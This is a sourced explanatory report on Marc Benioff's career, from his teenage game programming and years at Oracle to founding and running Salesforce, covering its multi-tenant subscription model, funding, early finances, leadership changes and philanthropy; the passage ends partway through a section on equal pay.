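# Marc Benioff: from Oracle to founding and leading Salesforce

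## Who is Marc Benioff, and what did he do before Salesforce?

Marc Benioff (born in San Francisco in 1964) is the co-founder, chair and chief executive of Salesforce, which sells business software over the internet. He features in debates about AI because Salesforce sells AI products to other companies and invests in some of the companies that build AI models, and because he speaks openly about both. In September 2026, at Salesforce's annual conference, Dreamforce, he interviewed Sam Altman of OpenAI and shared the keynote stage with Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Herrera (2026), in *Salesforce's Marc Benioff to AI industry*, reported that Benioff dismissed the fear that AI could wipe out humanity but thought product liability law could hold AI companies to account, as it does carmakers.

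### Enterprise software in the 1990s

Benioff has spent his career in enterprise software, the programs companies buy to run their operations. He made his name in customer relationship management (CRM), software that records a company's customers, sales leads and support cases. In *The Fresh Prince Of Software*, a magazine profile of Benioff, Adler (2003) explained that sales staff use CRM to follow each deal from first contact and to predict revenue. Adler noted that Benioff himself conceded the product was "mundane".

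In the 1990s, a company buying such a program paid for a licence up front, received the software on CD-ROM and installed it on its own computers, which it had to keep running. Fortune (2016) described this as the older model of Oracle, Microsoft, IBM and SAP. Deseret News (2005) listed installation, maintenance and eventual upgrades as further costs.

Those later costs could far exceed the cost of the licence. *Behind the Cloud*, Benioff's (2009) account of how Salesforce began, itemises the first-year cost of a low-end CRM system for 200 people.

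| Item | First-year cost |
|---|---|
| Licences, at $1,500 per user | $300,000 |
| Customisation and consulting | $1,200,000 |
| Hardware | $385,000 |
| Administrative staff | $100,000 |
| Support | $54,000 |
| Training | $30,000 |

The items add up to about $2.07 million, somewhat above the "$1.8 million" that Benioff says the total could exceed. Licences make up only about a seventh of the total. Installation took six to eighteen months. Benioff also cites the research firm Gartner as saying that customers never used 65% of the licences they bought from Siebel Systems, then the best-known CRM vendor. He was selling the alternative when he chose these figures, so they probably show the old model at its worst, but the newspapers described the same order of costs, with a fee first and then years of labour and equipment.

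### Games, college and Apple

Benioff started out as a programmer. At 14, by Adler's account, he was spending hours in a RadioShack teaching himself to use a computer. His first sale was a program called *How to Juggle*, which he sold for $75 to CLOAD, a magazine in Goleta, California, that mailed subscribers a monthly cassette of software for the TRS-80, an early home computer. When he told the story in 2024 in Stratechery's *An Interview with Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff about AI Abundance*, he thought he had been 15, but Salesforce's official biography, *Marc Benioff*, gives his age as 14. The evidence for the sale is his own account, although he says he still has the signed agreement somewhere.

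Benioff founded Liberty Software, a video game company, at 15, according to his official biography. One of his partners was a school friend, Steve Fisher, who decades later ran engineering at Salesforce. In 2017 posts reproduced by Business Insider, Benioff recalled that he wrote *Forgotten Island* in 1980, that it was published in 1981 and reissued under a new title in 1982, and that he made four adventure games with friends when they were 16 and 17. MobyGames' *Marc Russell Benioff*, a game-credits database entry, is consistent with these dates. It lists ten games between 1981 and 1984, nearly all for Atari's 8-bit home computers, and dates *Forgotten Island* to 1981. Atarimania's *Crypt of the Undead*, a collectors' catalogue page, lists him as the programmer and Liberty Software as the developer of that 1982 game, and includes a March 1983 magazine review that rated it three out of four.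 Adler wrote that the income bought Benioff a Toyota Supra and put him through college.

Benioff earned a bachelor's degree in business administration from the University of Southern California (USC) in 1986. He is a little proud of how unfashionable it was to graduate, and remarks in his 2019 book *Trailblazer* that Silicon Valley founders more often boast of dropping out.

Forty years later, Benioff recalled that a television commercial led to his job at Apple. By his account, he saw the advertisement for the new Macintosh in his fraternity house early in 1984 and called Apple the next day. He reached Guy Kawasaki, whose job was to get outsiders to write Macintosh programs. Benioff wanted to work in assembly language, which he had just used for a game cartridge, *Flapper*. Assembly code corresponds almost instruction for instruction to what the processor does, so it runs fast but is laborious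 to write. Kawasaki told him to buy two Macintoshes and connect them with a cable, so that he could compile a program on one and debug it on the other. The development system did not work, and when Benioff called back to complain, Kawasaki asked whether he would come to Apple for a few months to help fix it. Business Insider's *The rise of Marc Benioff, the flashy billionaire founder of Salesforce* places the internship in the Macintosh division under Steve Jobs, and quotes Benioff's later view that the summer taught him an entrepreneur could "encourage revolutionary ideas".

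Benioff stayed with Apple in other roles while he finished his degree. A manager there told him that he was good at technical work but poor at selling. His entrepreneurship professors at USC similarly advised him to learn to sell before starting a company. An Apple colleague gave him the name of Gary Gibson, a sales executive at Oracle. Benioff remembers waiting three hours in Oracle's lobby because Gibson had forgotten the interview, then talking for two hours and showing off his games until Gibson hired him.

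### Thirteen years at Oracle

Oracle, run by its co-founder Larry Ellison, sold database software, which large organisations used to store and search their records. Benioff started there in 1986 (the day after his graduation, according to Adler), answering calls to the company's toll-free number. He moved into sales, and Oracle named him its Rookie of the Year when he was 23. He then went into marketing and product development.

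Benioff became a vice president at Oracle by the age of 27, and quite possibly at 26. Adler dates the promotion to three years after the rookie award, which makes him 26, and *The rise of Marc Benioff* says "by age 26". The firmest evidence is two Oracle press releases from April 1992, when he was 27. Oracle (1992) quoted him on 27 April as corporate vice president of its New Technology Division, and had used the same title for him eleven days earlier. The releases prove only that he already held the post. Adler and Salesforce's biography both say he was the youngest vice president in Oracle's history, but neither supports this with an Oracle document. His pay is even less certain. Adler gives $300,000 a year, while Salesforce Ben, a website for Salesforce users, cites *Trailblazer* for more than $1 million. Commissions or stock might explain the gap.

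The 1992 releases also show what he was in charge of. The 27 April release was for Oracle Card for Pen Computing. Oracle Card let developers build an application's user interface on a Windows PC or a Macintosh, while the data stayed in an Oracle database. The pen version ran on computers that people wrote on with a stylus, and it could store their handwriting in the database stroke by stroke. Bill Gates had demonstrated it three weeks earlier, when Microsoft introduced its own pen software. This kind of product was new for Oracle. Tech Monitor, covering the launch of the original Oracle Card, judged it one of the first tools of its kind for Windows 3.0 from a relational database maker, although Gupta Technologies had narrowly beaten Oracle to it.

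Adler, who interviewed dozens of people who knew Benioff and Ellison, found that Oracle's staff remembered Benioff chiefly for his product launches, many of which helped Oracle move from mainframe to PC products. One launch was for a tool that helped companies write their own applications, and some called the tool the dullest product ever. Benioff named it Project X, kept its contents secret, and required anyone attending the announcement to sign a non-disclosure agreement three days in advance. People tried to storm the doors of the Moscone Center in San Francisco, and Benioff got a standing ovation. Oracle went on to launch most of its products in the same style.

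By then Benioff ran a nearly independent division, for long periods from a smaller building across the street from headquarters, and could spend $1 million on a launch, but he had critics inside the company. Ray Lane, a former president of Oracle, told Adler that Benioff had good ideas but "didn't create a lot of revenue" and had no respect for the organisation. Others complained that his products copied Microsoft's and Apple's. Oracle Card gives that complaint some support, since Oracle itself described it as an extension of Spinnaker Plus, another firm's program that had started as a clone of Apple's HyperCard. Benioff replied that a high rate of innovation brings a high rate of failure, and that he had led the development of products that earned substantial revenue. Without sales figures for his division, nobody outside Oracle can settle the matter. Adler's 2003 account of the dispute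 is worth trusting because it gives both sides, although Adler and Benioff wrote *Behind the Cloud* together a few years later.

Salesforce's IPO prospectus, filed in December 2003, lists Benioff's last position at Oracle as senior vice president. Benioff says he already held that rank in 1996.

Benioff credits Ellison with much of what he learned at Oracle. Business Insider's *How Marc Benioff kicked Larry Ellison off Salesforce's board* reprints an interview from 2000 in which he says he worked for Ellison "pretty much" directly for his entire career there, and that Ellison "taught me a lot". The claim about working directly for Ellison is exaggerated, since Benioff began on the telephones and, in the Stratechery interview, dates their close working relationship to after his move into marketing. The two were certainly friends who sailed the Mediterranean on Ellison's yacht and spent Thanksgiving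 together, and colleagues spread a rumour that Benioff was Ellison's nephew. Kim points out in *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff built a $50 billion empire* that *Behind the Cloud* has a short passage of seven lessons from Ellison. The first, in Business Insider's list, is "Always have a vision". Deseret News thought Benioff had also picked up his showmanship from Ellison, and the Project X launch suggests that he had it well before he left Oracle.

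In Business Insider's *Working at Oracle gave me a 'really empty feeling'*, Benioff recalls that the products, deals and share price were all doing well, but he kept thinking a company could be more than this. He said so after building Salesforce, which had charity in its founding plan, and hindsight may have sharpened the feeling. But he was evidently restless at the time, because he stopped work in 1996.

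### The sabbatical and Siebel Systems

Benioff was 31 and, Adler wrote, "rich, powerful, and lost". With Ellison's approval he took about six months off. He writes in *Behind the Cloud* that he spent three months in a rented hut on the Big Island of Hawaii and two months travelling in India with a friend, Arjun Gupta. Amazon had impressed him, and during a swim in Hawaii he told Terry Garnett, a former Oracle colleague turned investor, that he wanted to give businesses what consumers had on the web. In India he met the Dalai Lama and several Hindu teachers. He gives most weight to Mata Amritanandamayi, who is known for embracing everyone who visits her. She persuaded him that he could do business and charitable work at the same time, and answered "Not yet" when he told her that he was thinking of leaving Oracle.

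Lane and Evan Goldberg, a friend from Oracle, both told Adler that Benioff came back from the sabbatical a changed man, as likely to discuss getting in touch with oneself as a product. But only Benioff has described what the teachers told him and what he planned on the beach, and his versions differ. In the 2009 book, the idea for Salesforce had been "simmering since 1996", and he began to think of CRM as a service while in Hawaii. In the 2024 interview, he said he returned from Hawaii and described to Ellison an online human resources company to be named You. Ellison suggested more time off, and Benioff left for India. Adler, whose account is the earliest of the three, dates the idea for Salesforce to the autumn of 1998 and adds that several people claimed it, including Ellison. All three accounts would be consistent if Benioff had broadly concluded in 1996 that business software would move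 to the web, then gradually settled on CRM over the next two years.

Benioff went back to Oracle in the meantime. His last job there was with Oracle's Promise, a $100 million foundation he started to put internet computers in classrooms. He arrived at noon and went home at three, which left him time to think.

Siebel Systems drew him to CRM in particular. Tom Siebel had worked with him at Oracle, where Siebel developed a program for salespeople to track their leads and accounts, then left to build a company on the same idea. Benioff was an early investor. Siebel Systems went public while he was in Hawaii, and he made what he calls a great return. He liked the idea behind the software but knew it had the usual faults of enterprise software. It took months or years to customise, and only large companies could afford it.

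Some time before the autumn of 1998, Benioff took a proposal to Tom Siebel. Siebel's customers would pay a subscription of $50 to $100 per user per month, and the supplier would run the software on its own machines, with nothing for customers to install. For 200 users, that comes to between $120,000 and $240,000 a year, compared with about $2 million for the conventional system in its first year, though much of the cost of a licence falls in that year while subscription payments continue. Siebel liked the plan enough to offer him a job. But as they talked further, Benioff concluded that Siebel saw a use for it only in his small-business division, a tiny part of the company's market. Benioff thought it would replace all conventional business software, and decided to pursue it on his own.

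The only source for this story is Benioff's own book, *Behind the Cloud*, written roughly a decade later. He says he told nobody about the plan between those talks and a lunch in the autumn of 1998, so Tom Siebel is the only other witness. Benioff also wrote the book after Siebel Systems had declined. The company was worth $50 billion in early 2001, but in 2005 it agreed to sell itself to Oracle for $5.85 billion. Deseret News listed the rise of online software among the reasons for its decline. Keeping the online version for small customers would have looked like ordinary caution in the late 1990s, when large companies were still paying for licences.

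## How did he found Salesforce, and how does its subscription model work?

In the autumn of 1998, Benioff had lunch with Bobby Yazdani, a friend from Oracle who had founded the software company Saba. Yazdani had three contractors who knew both sales software and large internet applications. They ran their own firm, Left Coast Software, and had turned down his offer to buy it. Yazdani introduced Benioff to one of them, Parker Harris. By Benioff's account, Harris was just back from a six-week trek in Nepal and wanted to do something more meaningful than help salespeople sell. Benioff won him over with the engineering problem of building a single service that every customer could use at once. He also promised an office in San Francisco, which would spare Harris a long commute.

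On a Saturday morning in November 1998, Harris and his partners, Dave Moellenhoff and Frank Dominguez, came to Benioff's house on Telegraph Hill to read a short business plan. Moellenhoff called it "a crackpot idea". He argued that each sale to a company would take a great deal of time, and he saw no reason for customers to trust the service. Benioff replied that they would not be selling software at all. The three developers joined him, though Moellenhoff turned out to be right about how much effort selling would take.

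Accounts of the founding date differ by a month. Salesforce's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2003), the prospectus for its share offering, dates the company from 3 February 1999. Salesforce (2019) celebrates 8 March, the day the four men started work in a one-bedroom apartment in San Francisco, and Computerworld's *A brief history of Salesforce.com* also gives March. The service went on sale in February 2000. At first it only helped salespeople track leads and deals, but by 2002 it also covered marketing and customer support.

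### Who paid for it

Salesforce raised $64.4 million by selling preferred shares, which investors later converted into common shares. The prospectus lists each round and what Benioff bought in it.

| Round | Date | Price per share | Total raised | Benioff's purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | April 1999 | $0.02 | $517,000 | $440,000 |
| Series B | June 1999 | $0.30 | $3,776,504 | $412,500 |
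| Series C | November 1999 | $1.75 | $13,171,620 | $1,000,000 |
| Series D | March 2000 to June 2001 | $3.89 | $46,910,910 | $4,249,031 |
| Total | | | $64,376,034 | $6,101,531 |

Benioff put in less than a tenth of the money, but he bought 85% of the first round, when a share cost two cents. He also bought 10.5 million common shares for $30,000. In December 2003 he still owned 31.6% of the company. Halsey Minor, the founder of the technology site CNET, had paid $19.5 million for preferred shares and owned 10.2%. Harris held 2.7% and Moellenhoff 1.8%.

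Salesforce was lucky to receive about $30 million of its Series D money on 30 March 2000, less than three weeks after the Nasdaq peaked and the dot-com crash began.

Larry Ellison was another early backer. According to Business Insider's *The epic 30-year love-hate relationship of billionaire CEOs*, Benioff had been running Salesforce for 90 days when Ellison suggested he take a leave of absence from Oracle. Ellison said he could return if Salesforce failed, and asked him to take no more than three Oracle people. Ellison joined the board and invested $2 million, which Techdirt's *SalesForce.com Asks Ellison to Leave the Board* described as his own money.

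Business Insider calls this the first $2 million, which is hard to reconcile with the prospectus. Benioff, Harris and Moellenhoff bought nearly all of the April 1999 round. In June, the insiders and large shareholders named in the prospectus bought about $2.5 million of the $3.8 million in shares sold, which left at most $1.3 million for everyone else. If Ellison bought preferred shares, as the other investors did, at least part of his money came in November 1999 or later.

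Ellison lost his seat on Salesforce's board in 2000, after Oracle began developing a competing online service. Benioff told the Mercury News, in an interview reprinted by Business Insider, that Ellison had always said Oracle's product would be for large businesses only. When Benioff asked him to resign, Ellison replied that "it would be much cooler if you just threw me off the board". Deseret News gave a harsher version, also from Benioff's side, in which Benioff had concluded that Ellison was taking Salesforce's ideas and passing them to Oracle.

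Techdirt's *Using Board Members To Tweak Competitors* (2005) noted that Ellison kept his investment in Salesforce, and Deseret News put his stake at under 4% in 2005. Salesforce also continued to run its service on Oracle's database.

### One system for every customer

The model Benioff had proposed to Tom Siebel is now called software as a service (SaaS). Customers use the program through a web browser. In 2003 all of Salesforce's main computers were in one rented facility in Sunnyvale, California.

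Companies called application service providers already ran other firms' business software over the internet, typically with a separate copy for each customer. Each new customer therefore meant another installation to maintain and often more servers. Salesforce put all its customers on one shared copy and kept their data apart, a design called multi-tenancy. As O'Reilly's *Multitenant Applications* explains, the supplier then needs only the hardware and staff for a single system, however many organisations use it.

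Companies want different things from the same program. A wine merchant might want to record each buyer's favourite region, while a bank might want to record credit limits. In an ordinary database, an engineer would add a column to a table for each. With thousands of customers making such changes every day, the tables would become unmanageable, and altering a table can lock out everyone else using it.

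Weissman and Bobrowski (2009), in *The design of the force.com multitenant internet application development platform*, argue that the best answer is to build the system around metadata, meaning data that describes other data. The two Salesforce engineers were writing about a platform that then served more than 55,000 organisations. Salesforce's *Platform Multitenant Architecture* sets out how this works:

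1. When the wine merchant adds a field, the system leaves the database's structure alone. It writes one row in a shared list of field definitions, giving the merchant's identification number (its OrgID), the name and type of the field, and the generic column that will hold its values.
2. The values go into a very wide table that all customers share. Its generic columns store everything as text, so one column can hold a wine region in the merchant's rows and a credit limit in the bank's.
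3. When a bank employee opens a record, the program looks up the bank's definitions, fetches only rows that carry the bank's OrgID, and turns the text back into numbers or dates.
4. The database is split into sections by OrgID, so a search covers only one customer's section.

This flexibility makes searching harder. A database normally finds records quickly with an index, but an index is of little use on a column that mixes regions with credit limits. The system therefore copies searchable values into extra tables, sorted by type. DBMS2's *The database architecture of salesforce.com, force.com, and database.com* (2011), a post on a database analyst's blog, praised an earlier Salesforce white paper on the design but criticized it for presenting things Salesforce had to do to make multi-tenancy work as advantages of multi-tenancy. The criticism is fair, because a customer with its own copy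 of a program would not need most of these mechanisms.

The clearest benefit to customers is easier upgrades. Salesforce's *A Multitenant Architecture* explains that all users are on the same version and get each upgrade at the same time, so nobody has to install anything. Customers also cannot postpone an upgrade. Having a single version kept Salesforce's development costs low, at $4.6 million, or 9% of revenue, in fiscal 2003.

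Sharing also means that one failure can stop every customer's work. In 2003 Salesforce warned investors that the backup computers at its San Francisco headquarters might be close enough to Sunnyvale to be hit by the same earthquake.

Customers pay per seat, or for each person who uses the service. In 2003, contracts usually ran for 12 to 24 months, and Salesforce generally billed quarterly or annually in advance. Per-seat pricing ties Salesforce's revenue to the number of people its customers employ, which has become a worry now that AI agents can do some of those employees' work.

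### What 200 users would pay

The prospectus supports the subscription side of Benioff's 200-user comparison, which put the price at $50 to $100 per user per month. Subscription revenue divided by the average number of paying subscribers was roughly $43 a month in fiscal 2002, $61 in fiscal 2003 and $70 in the next nine months.

The comparison's other figure, about $2.07 million for a licensed system in its first year, is easier to dispute. It includes $1.2 million for customisation and consulting, and the comparison assumes that a subscriber would need neither. But Salesforce began selling consulting in fiscal 2003, and by the following year consulting and training brought in 11% of its revenue. If both buyers needed the same customisation and consulting, that cost would cancel out, leaving $869,000 for the licensed system in its first year. If its buyer then kept paying the book's $154,000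 a year for support and administrators, a subscriber paying the top price of $240,000 a year would have spent more in total after about eight years. The subscription is still cheaper for most of a typical system's life, but by much less than the first-year figures suggest.

The example also leaves out the subscriber's costs for training and moving old data, and it doesn't account for how much less the early Salesforce service could do. Benioff is more careful in his summary than in his list of costs, claiming only that the fees came to "less than half the cost of the traditional systems".

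A company with 200 users was also far larger than the typical Salesforce customer. In October 2003, Salesforce had 7,931 customers and 111,866 paying subscribers, or about 14 subscribers per customer. Without Salesforce, many firms of that size would probably have used a spreadsheet.

CRM projects often failed, which gave large buyers another reason to prefer a subscription. The prospectus cites AMR Research, which interviewed 80 customers that the leading vendors used as references. It found that 12% of projects never got going, 47% had serious trouble getting staff to use the system, and another 25% worked but delivered no clear value. If a project failed, a subscriber could at least decline to renew, while a company that had paid for licences and consultants could not get that money back.

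### Why the losses came first

A subscription business spends money to win a customer well before it can count all the revenue. If a salesperson signs up 200 users at $60 a month each for a year, starting on 1 December, the contract is worth $144,000. Salesforce's fiscal year ends on 31 January, so it counts only $24,000 as revenue that year. It has already recorded the salesperson's pay and the advertising used to attract the customer as expenses, and this mismatch looks worse when the company grows faster.

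| | Fiscal 2001 | Fiscal 2002 | Fiscal 2003 | Nine months to October 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5.4m | $22.4m | $51.0m | $66.0m |
| Marketing and sales costs | $25.4m | $25.2m | $33.1m | $37.3m |
| Net profit or loss | −$31.7m | −$29.2m | −$9.3m | $4.7m |
| Cash from operations | −$26.7m | −$13.2m | $5.2m | $15.7m |
| Paying subscribers at end | 30,451 | 53,056 | 76,724 | 111,866 |

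In fiscal 2001 Salesforce spent almost five dollars on marketing and sales for every dollar of revenue, as Moellenhoff had feared. The crash then made it hard to raise more money. At the end of January 2002 the company had $11.7 million left, which would last less than a year at the rate its operations had been using cash. Salesforce, with Benioff as chief executive since 2001, survived because existing customers kept paying and selling costs rose much more slowly than revenue.

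Billing in advance helped too. Operations produced $5.2 million of cash in fiscal 2003, a year in which the accounts still showed a loss.

Salesforce's first profit, $4.7 million over nine months, included a $4.3 million non-cash gain, because the company had earlier set money aside for rent on offices it had abandoned and no longer owed all of it. Salesforce had also begun to spread sales commissions over the length of each contract instead of charging them at once, which reduced costs in those nine months by another $3.3 million. Without the gain and the accounting change, it would have made a small loss. Spreading commissions is a reasonable way to match costs to revenue, but the change makes the 2003 results harder to compare with those from 2001.

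Salesforce's *Amendment No. 7 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2004) revised the losses slightly, to $28.6 million for fiscal 2002 and $9.7 million for fiscal 2003. For fiscal 2004 it reported a profit of $3.5 million on revenue of $96.0 million. Nearly all of the profit again came from the abandoned offices.

### "The end of software"

Benioff turned the argument he had used on Moellenhoff into an advertising campaign. Salesforce adopted a "No Software" logo and aimed its publicity at Siebel Systems. In February 2000 it hired actors to picket a Siebel user conference in San Francisco with anti-software placards. He later told Deseret News that he wanted competitors to attack "with angry, virulent energy", which he could turn into market share.

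The slogan was not literally true. Salesforce's service was a large program written in Java and Oracle's database language, but customers no longer had to install it themselves. The old model was also far from over. The research firm IDC estimated that companies spent about $7.1 billion on CRM programs in 2002, and Salesforce's revenue was less than 1% of that. But a start-up gained a lot from being seen as Siebel's main rival. By late 2003, Siebel was selling its own online service and had bought UpShot, one of Salesforce's online competitors.

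### The 2004 share offering

Benioff's taste for publicity caused trouble when Salesforce went public. American securities law limits what a company may say while it is registering shares, so that investors rely on the prospectus, which lists the risks, rather than on press coverage. Lawyers call violations "gun jumping".

Salesforce filed its prospectus in December 2003. On 9 May 2004 the New York Times published a long article on the company and its offering that quoted Benioff, after a reporter had spent most of a day with him. Four days later Salesforce halted the offering to let the effect of the publicity fade. It also had to add a warning to the prospectus that if a court found that the article broke the law, the company might have to buy back the shares at the original price for up to a year.

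The delay lasted about six weeks. On 22 June Salesforce was offering 10 million shares at an expected $9 to $10 each, and it sold them at $11. The interview seems to have done no lasting damage. Deseret News valued Benioff's stake at about $650 million in November 2005.

### *Behind the Cloud* as a guide and as evidence

*Behind the Cloud*, which Benioff wrote with Carlye Adler, is both a history of the company and a manual for founders. Its nine "playbooks", on subjects from marketing to finance, are made up of short "plays" that each tell a story and draw advice from it. Much of the advice is sensible, such as sharing an idea early with people who might help. But it is based on one successful company, so readers can't tell how many founders did the same things and failed. Some of it also suited Benioff's circumstances better than most people's, since few founders can take months off to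 think, then put in $6 million of their own money and call on Larry Ellison.

The book is more reliable about events than about who deserves credit for them. Its subscription prices match the accounts, and it includes Moellenhoff's objections, which a purely flattering book might have left out. But Benioff usually gets the best lines in the conversations, and he was running the company whose product the book praises. He admits that "cloud computing" and "software as a service" were not yet in use when he started. In 2003 his own prospectus used the term "on-demand application services".

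Businesses had rented time on shared remote computers since the 1960s, and application service providers were hosting business programs before Salesforce launched. Salesforce itself names eBay and My Yahoo!, both running before 1999, as examples of multi-tenant systems. Journalists have often overstated Salesforce's originality. Harrison, in *Salesforce's Database in the Clouds*, calls it "the pioneer of software as a service". The nearest rival for that title is NetSuite, which Evan Goldberg, Benioff's friend from Oracle, founded in 1998 with Ellison's money to sell accounting software over the web. Ellison controlled NetSuite and also had a stake in Salesforce.

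Benioff has a much stronger claim to have made the model succeed commercially. By March 2004, the research firm Forrester ranked Salesforce first by market share in on-demand applications. Ellison was reluctant to give him the credit. *Oracle’s Ellison, Salesforce.com’s Benioff Trade Barbs on Cloud Computing Vision* (Pallatto, 2010) reports that the two men argued at Oracle's conference over whose products were true cloud computing.

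## How has he run Salesforce, and does his record match his case for business as a force for good?

Benioff has chaired Salesforce since 1999 and has been its chief executive since November 2001, twice sharing that job. For years he has argued for stakeholder capitalism, the view that a company should serve employees, customers and society as well as shareholders. His record partly supports the argument. Salesforce has given away a lot of money and software, and he has taken political stands that carried some commercial risk. But Salesforce laid off about 7,000 employees in 2023, while investors were demanding higher profits, and it has since paid shareholders far more than it has given to charities.

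### Chair and chief executive

| Period | Chief executive |
|---|---|
| 1999 to November 2001 | John Dillon |
| November 2001 to August 2018 | Benioff |
| August 2018 to February 2020 | Benioff and Keith Block |
| February 2020 to November 2021 | Benioff |
| November 2021 to January 2023 | Benioff and Bret Taylor |
| Since February 2023 | Benioff |

Dillon was an experienced software executive. Benioff became chief executive in November 2001, according to his biography in Salesforce's 2003 prospectus, during the cash shortage that followed the dot-com crash. The biography doesn't explain why he took over from Dillon. Later accounts often leave Dillon out. For instance, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Beyond Benioff* (2026) describes Benioff as running the company since 1999. That is wrong about his title, though as chair and largest shareholder he probably had the final say even before he became chief executive.

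Holding both posts is common in the United States, but its weakness is that Benioff leads the board that sets his pay and can dismiss him. Salesforce (2026) defended the arrangement in its proxy statement, the document sent to shareholders before their annual vote, arguing that Benioff knows the business best and that one leader can act decisively. It also pointed to its lead independent director, Arnold Donald, who can call meetings of the independent directors. Ten of the 13 nominees for the board in 2026 counted as independent.

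At least one shareholder disagreed. PRI's *Separate Chair & CEO at Salesforce.com, inc*, an entry in the responsible-investment network's database, records a proposal to split the posts between two people, on the grounds that a lead director is no substitute for an independent chair. PRI marks the proposal "omitted", so it presumably never went to a vote. The shareholder had a point, because Donald's powers are weaker than they first appear. He either approves the board's agenda or only "provides input and consults on" it.

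### The co-chief executives

Keith Block joined Salesforce from Oracle in 2013 and became co-chief executive in August 2018. He took charge of growth strategy and operations, while Benioff kept technology, marketing and culture. Salesforce (2020) announced on 25 February 2020 that Block was stepping down. Block spoke warmly of Benioff and said he was ready for his next chapter and would stay on as an adviser.

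Bret Taylor had risen through the product side. He had been president and chief operating officer since December 2019 when he became co-chief executive and vice chair of the board on 30 November 2021 (Salesforce, 2021). In the company's announcement, reposted by Futurum Group, Benioff called him "my trusted friend for years". Exactly a year later, Salesforce said Taylor would leave at the end of January 2023. Taylor said he wanted to return to his entrepreneurial roots, and Benioff called the news bittersweet. Taylor's later career fits that explanation, since he went on to co-found Sierra, which sells AI agents for customer service and competes with Salesforce.

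Neither man publicly complained about Benioff, but neither arrangement lasted much more than 18 months, which suggests that it is hard to share the top job with a founder who also chairs the board.

### Who might succeed him

24/7 Wall St. wrote in May 2026 that Benioff, who is now 62, had given no sign of wanting to leave. According to the 2026 proxy statement, a committee of independent directors periodically reviews plans for replacing him, including in an emergency. Shareholders raised his succession in meetings with the company during fiscal 2026.

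Robin Washington has been the most senior executive after Benioff. Fortune (2025) reported that she joined the board in 2013 and became its lead director in 2022, before Salesforce gave her a new job combining the duties of the chief operating and chief financial officers. Her pay package could be worth up to $38.5 million. She received another 47,059 restricted shares in March 2026, and 24/7 Wall St. cited the grant as evidence that the company had more management depth below Benioff than sceptics thought. But Washington is about two years older than Benioff, so she looks more like an emergency replacement than a long-term successor.

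Other possible successors have come and gone. Salesforce (2025) described Srinivas Tallapragada's promotion to president and chief engineering and customer success officer as part of its succession planning. Little more than a year later, Salesforce's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) announced that he would step down and become an adviser. Salesforce's leadership page now lists Miguel Milano as president and chief operating officer, but it also lists Washington under her combined title, so it is unclear how they divide their duties.

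### The argument of *Trailblazer*

Benioff set out his case for stakeholder capitalism in *Trailblazer* (2019), a bestseller that he wrote with Monica Langley, a Salesforce executive and former journalist. Its central claim is that values create value. Benioff argues that if a company earns the trust of the employees, customers and places it depends on, good people want to work there and customers stay, so shareholders gain too. He adds that chief executives have enough influence to change society and therefore a duty to use it.

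The opposing view is usually associated with the economist Milton Friedman, who argued in 1970 that a company's social responsibility is to increase its profits within the rules. On this view, managers who give company money to good causes are spending shareholders' money, and shareholders could choose their own causes.

The two sides differ in practice only when interests conflict. If treating employees well always raised profits, Friedman's managers would do it too, and stakeholder capitalism would add little beyond a longer view. When a choice helps employees but costs shareholders money, someone has to decide whose interests come first. Only shareholders elect Salesforce's directors, with one vote per share. Unlike the founders of Meta and Google, Benioff has no special class of stock that lets him outvote them, so he can favour other groups only while shareholders tolerate it.

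### The 1-1-1 model

Benioff's most widely copied idea is the 1-1-1 model, a charitable pledge that commits 1% of Salesforce's equity, 1% of its product and 1% of its employees' time to the community. Salesforce's official biography of Benioff says he created the model "on day 1" and that more than 20,000 companies have adopted it.

The 2003 prospectus partly confirms this. The Salesforce foundation received its charter in January 1999, a month before the company itself. The equity came later, in June 2002, when Salesforce gave the foundation warrants (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) for 500,000 shares at $1.10 each. By October 2003, when the company had about 89.1 million shares, the foundation also owned 286,000 shares, but these were gifts from officers and employees.

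| | Shares | Part of the company | Value at the 2004 offer price of $11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrants from Salesforce | 500,000 | 0.56% | $4.95m, after paying $1.10 a share |
| Shares from officers and employees | 286,000 | 0.32% | $3.15m |
| Foundation's total | 786,000 | 0.88% | $8.10m |
| A full 1% | 891,000 | 1.00% | $9.80m |

The foundation therefore had close to 1% only if the employees' gifts are counted. Salesforce itself contributed a little over half of that, and its warrants were less generous than a gift of shares. Their $1.10 price was the same as two senior executives paid for stock later in 2002, so the warrants would become valuable only if the share price rose, which it did, tenfold in two years.

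Salesforce reports in its 2026 proxy statement that it has given nearly $1 billion in grants and more than 10 million volunteer hours since the start, and has provided free or heavily discounted software to over 64,000 nonprofits. The volunteer figure is plausible, since 1% of working time for a workforce of 70,000 is about 1.4 million hours a year. At that rate, 10 million hours would take about seven years, though the company was much smaller for most of its history.

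The software is harder to value because an extra customer on a shared system costs Salesforce little. The list price would therefore overstate what the company gives up, although a charity that could not otherwise afford the product still gets the full benefit. The grants also look modest next to the $14.3 billion that Salesforce returned to shareholders in fiscal 2026 alone. Salesforce never promised a share of its profits, so this doesn't break the pledge, but "1%" can easily sound like more than it is.

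### World Economic Forum posts

The World Economic Forum is a Swiss foundation best known for its annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos. Its founder, Klaus Schwab, has promoted stakeholder capitalism since the 1970s, so Benioff's involvement fits the case he makes in his book.

| Role | What it involves | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Young Global Leader | Meetings and training for promising leaders | Usually dated to 2009; a fixed-term programme |
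| Trustee | Overseeing the forum's strategy and leadership | Start date unclear; current in April 2026 |
| First chair, Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, San Francisco | Guiding a centre where officials and companies work on rules for new technology | Centre opened in 2017; still listed in April 2026 |
| Co-founder and backer of 1t.org | Funding a project to conserve, restore and grow a trillion trees | Since January 2020 |

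The 2009 date is doubtful, because Benioff turned 45 that year and the programme is for people under 40. It is also unclear whether he still runs the San Francisco centre, because Salesforce describes him as its "inaugural chair", which would be true even if he had left. The trusteeship is the only post he certainly still held in April 2026.

Salesforce's *FY26 Stakeholder Impact Report* puts the number of trees conserved, restored or grown with the company's help at 65 million, towards its target of 100 million. That is good progress, but even 100 million would be only one ten-thousandth of the trillion-tree goal, so the project depends almost entirely on other people.

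### Equal pay and Indiana

In 2015 Cindy Robbins, Salesforce's head of personnel, told Benioff that the company might be paying women less than men for the same work. He doubted it at first but agreed to a salary review. The review found unexplained differences, and Salesforce spent about $8 million between 2015 and 2017 to correct pay gaps by gender, race and ethnicity. It repeated the process because new employees and acquired companies brought new gaps.

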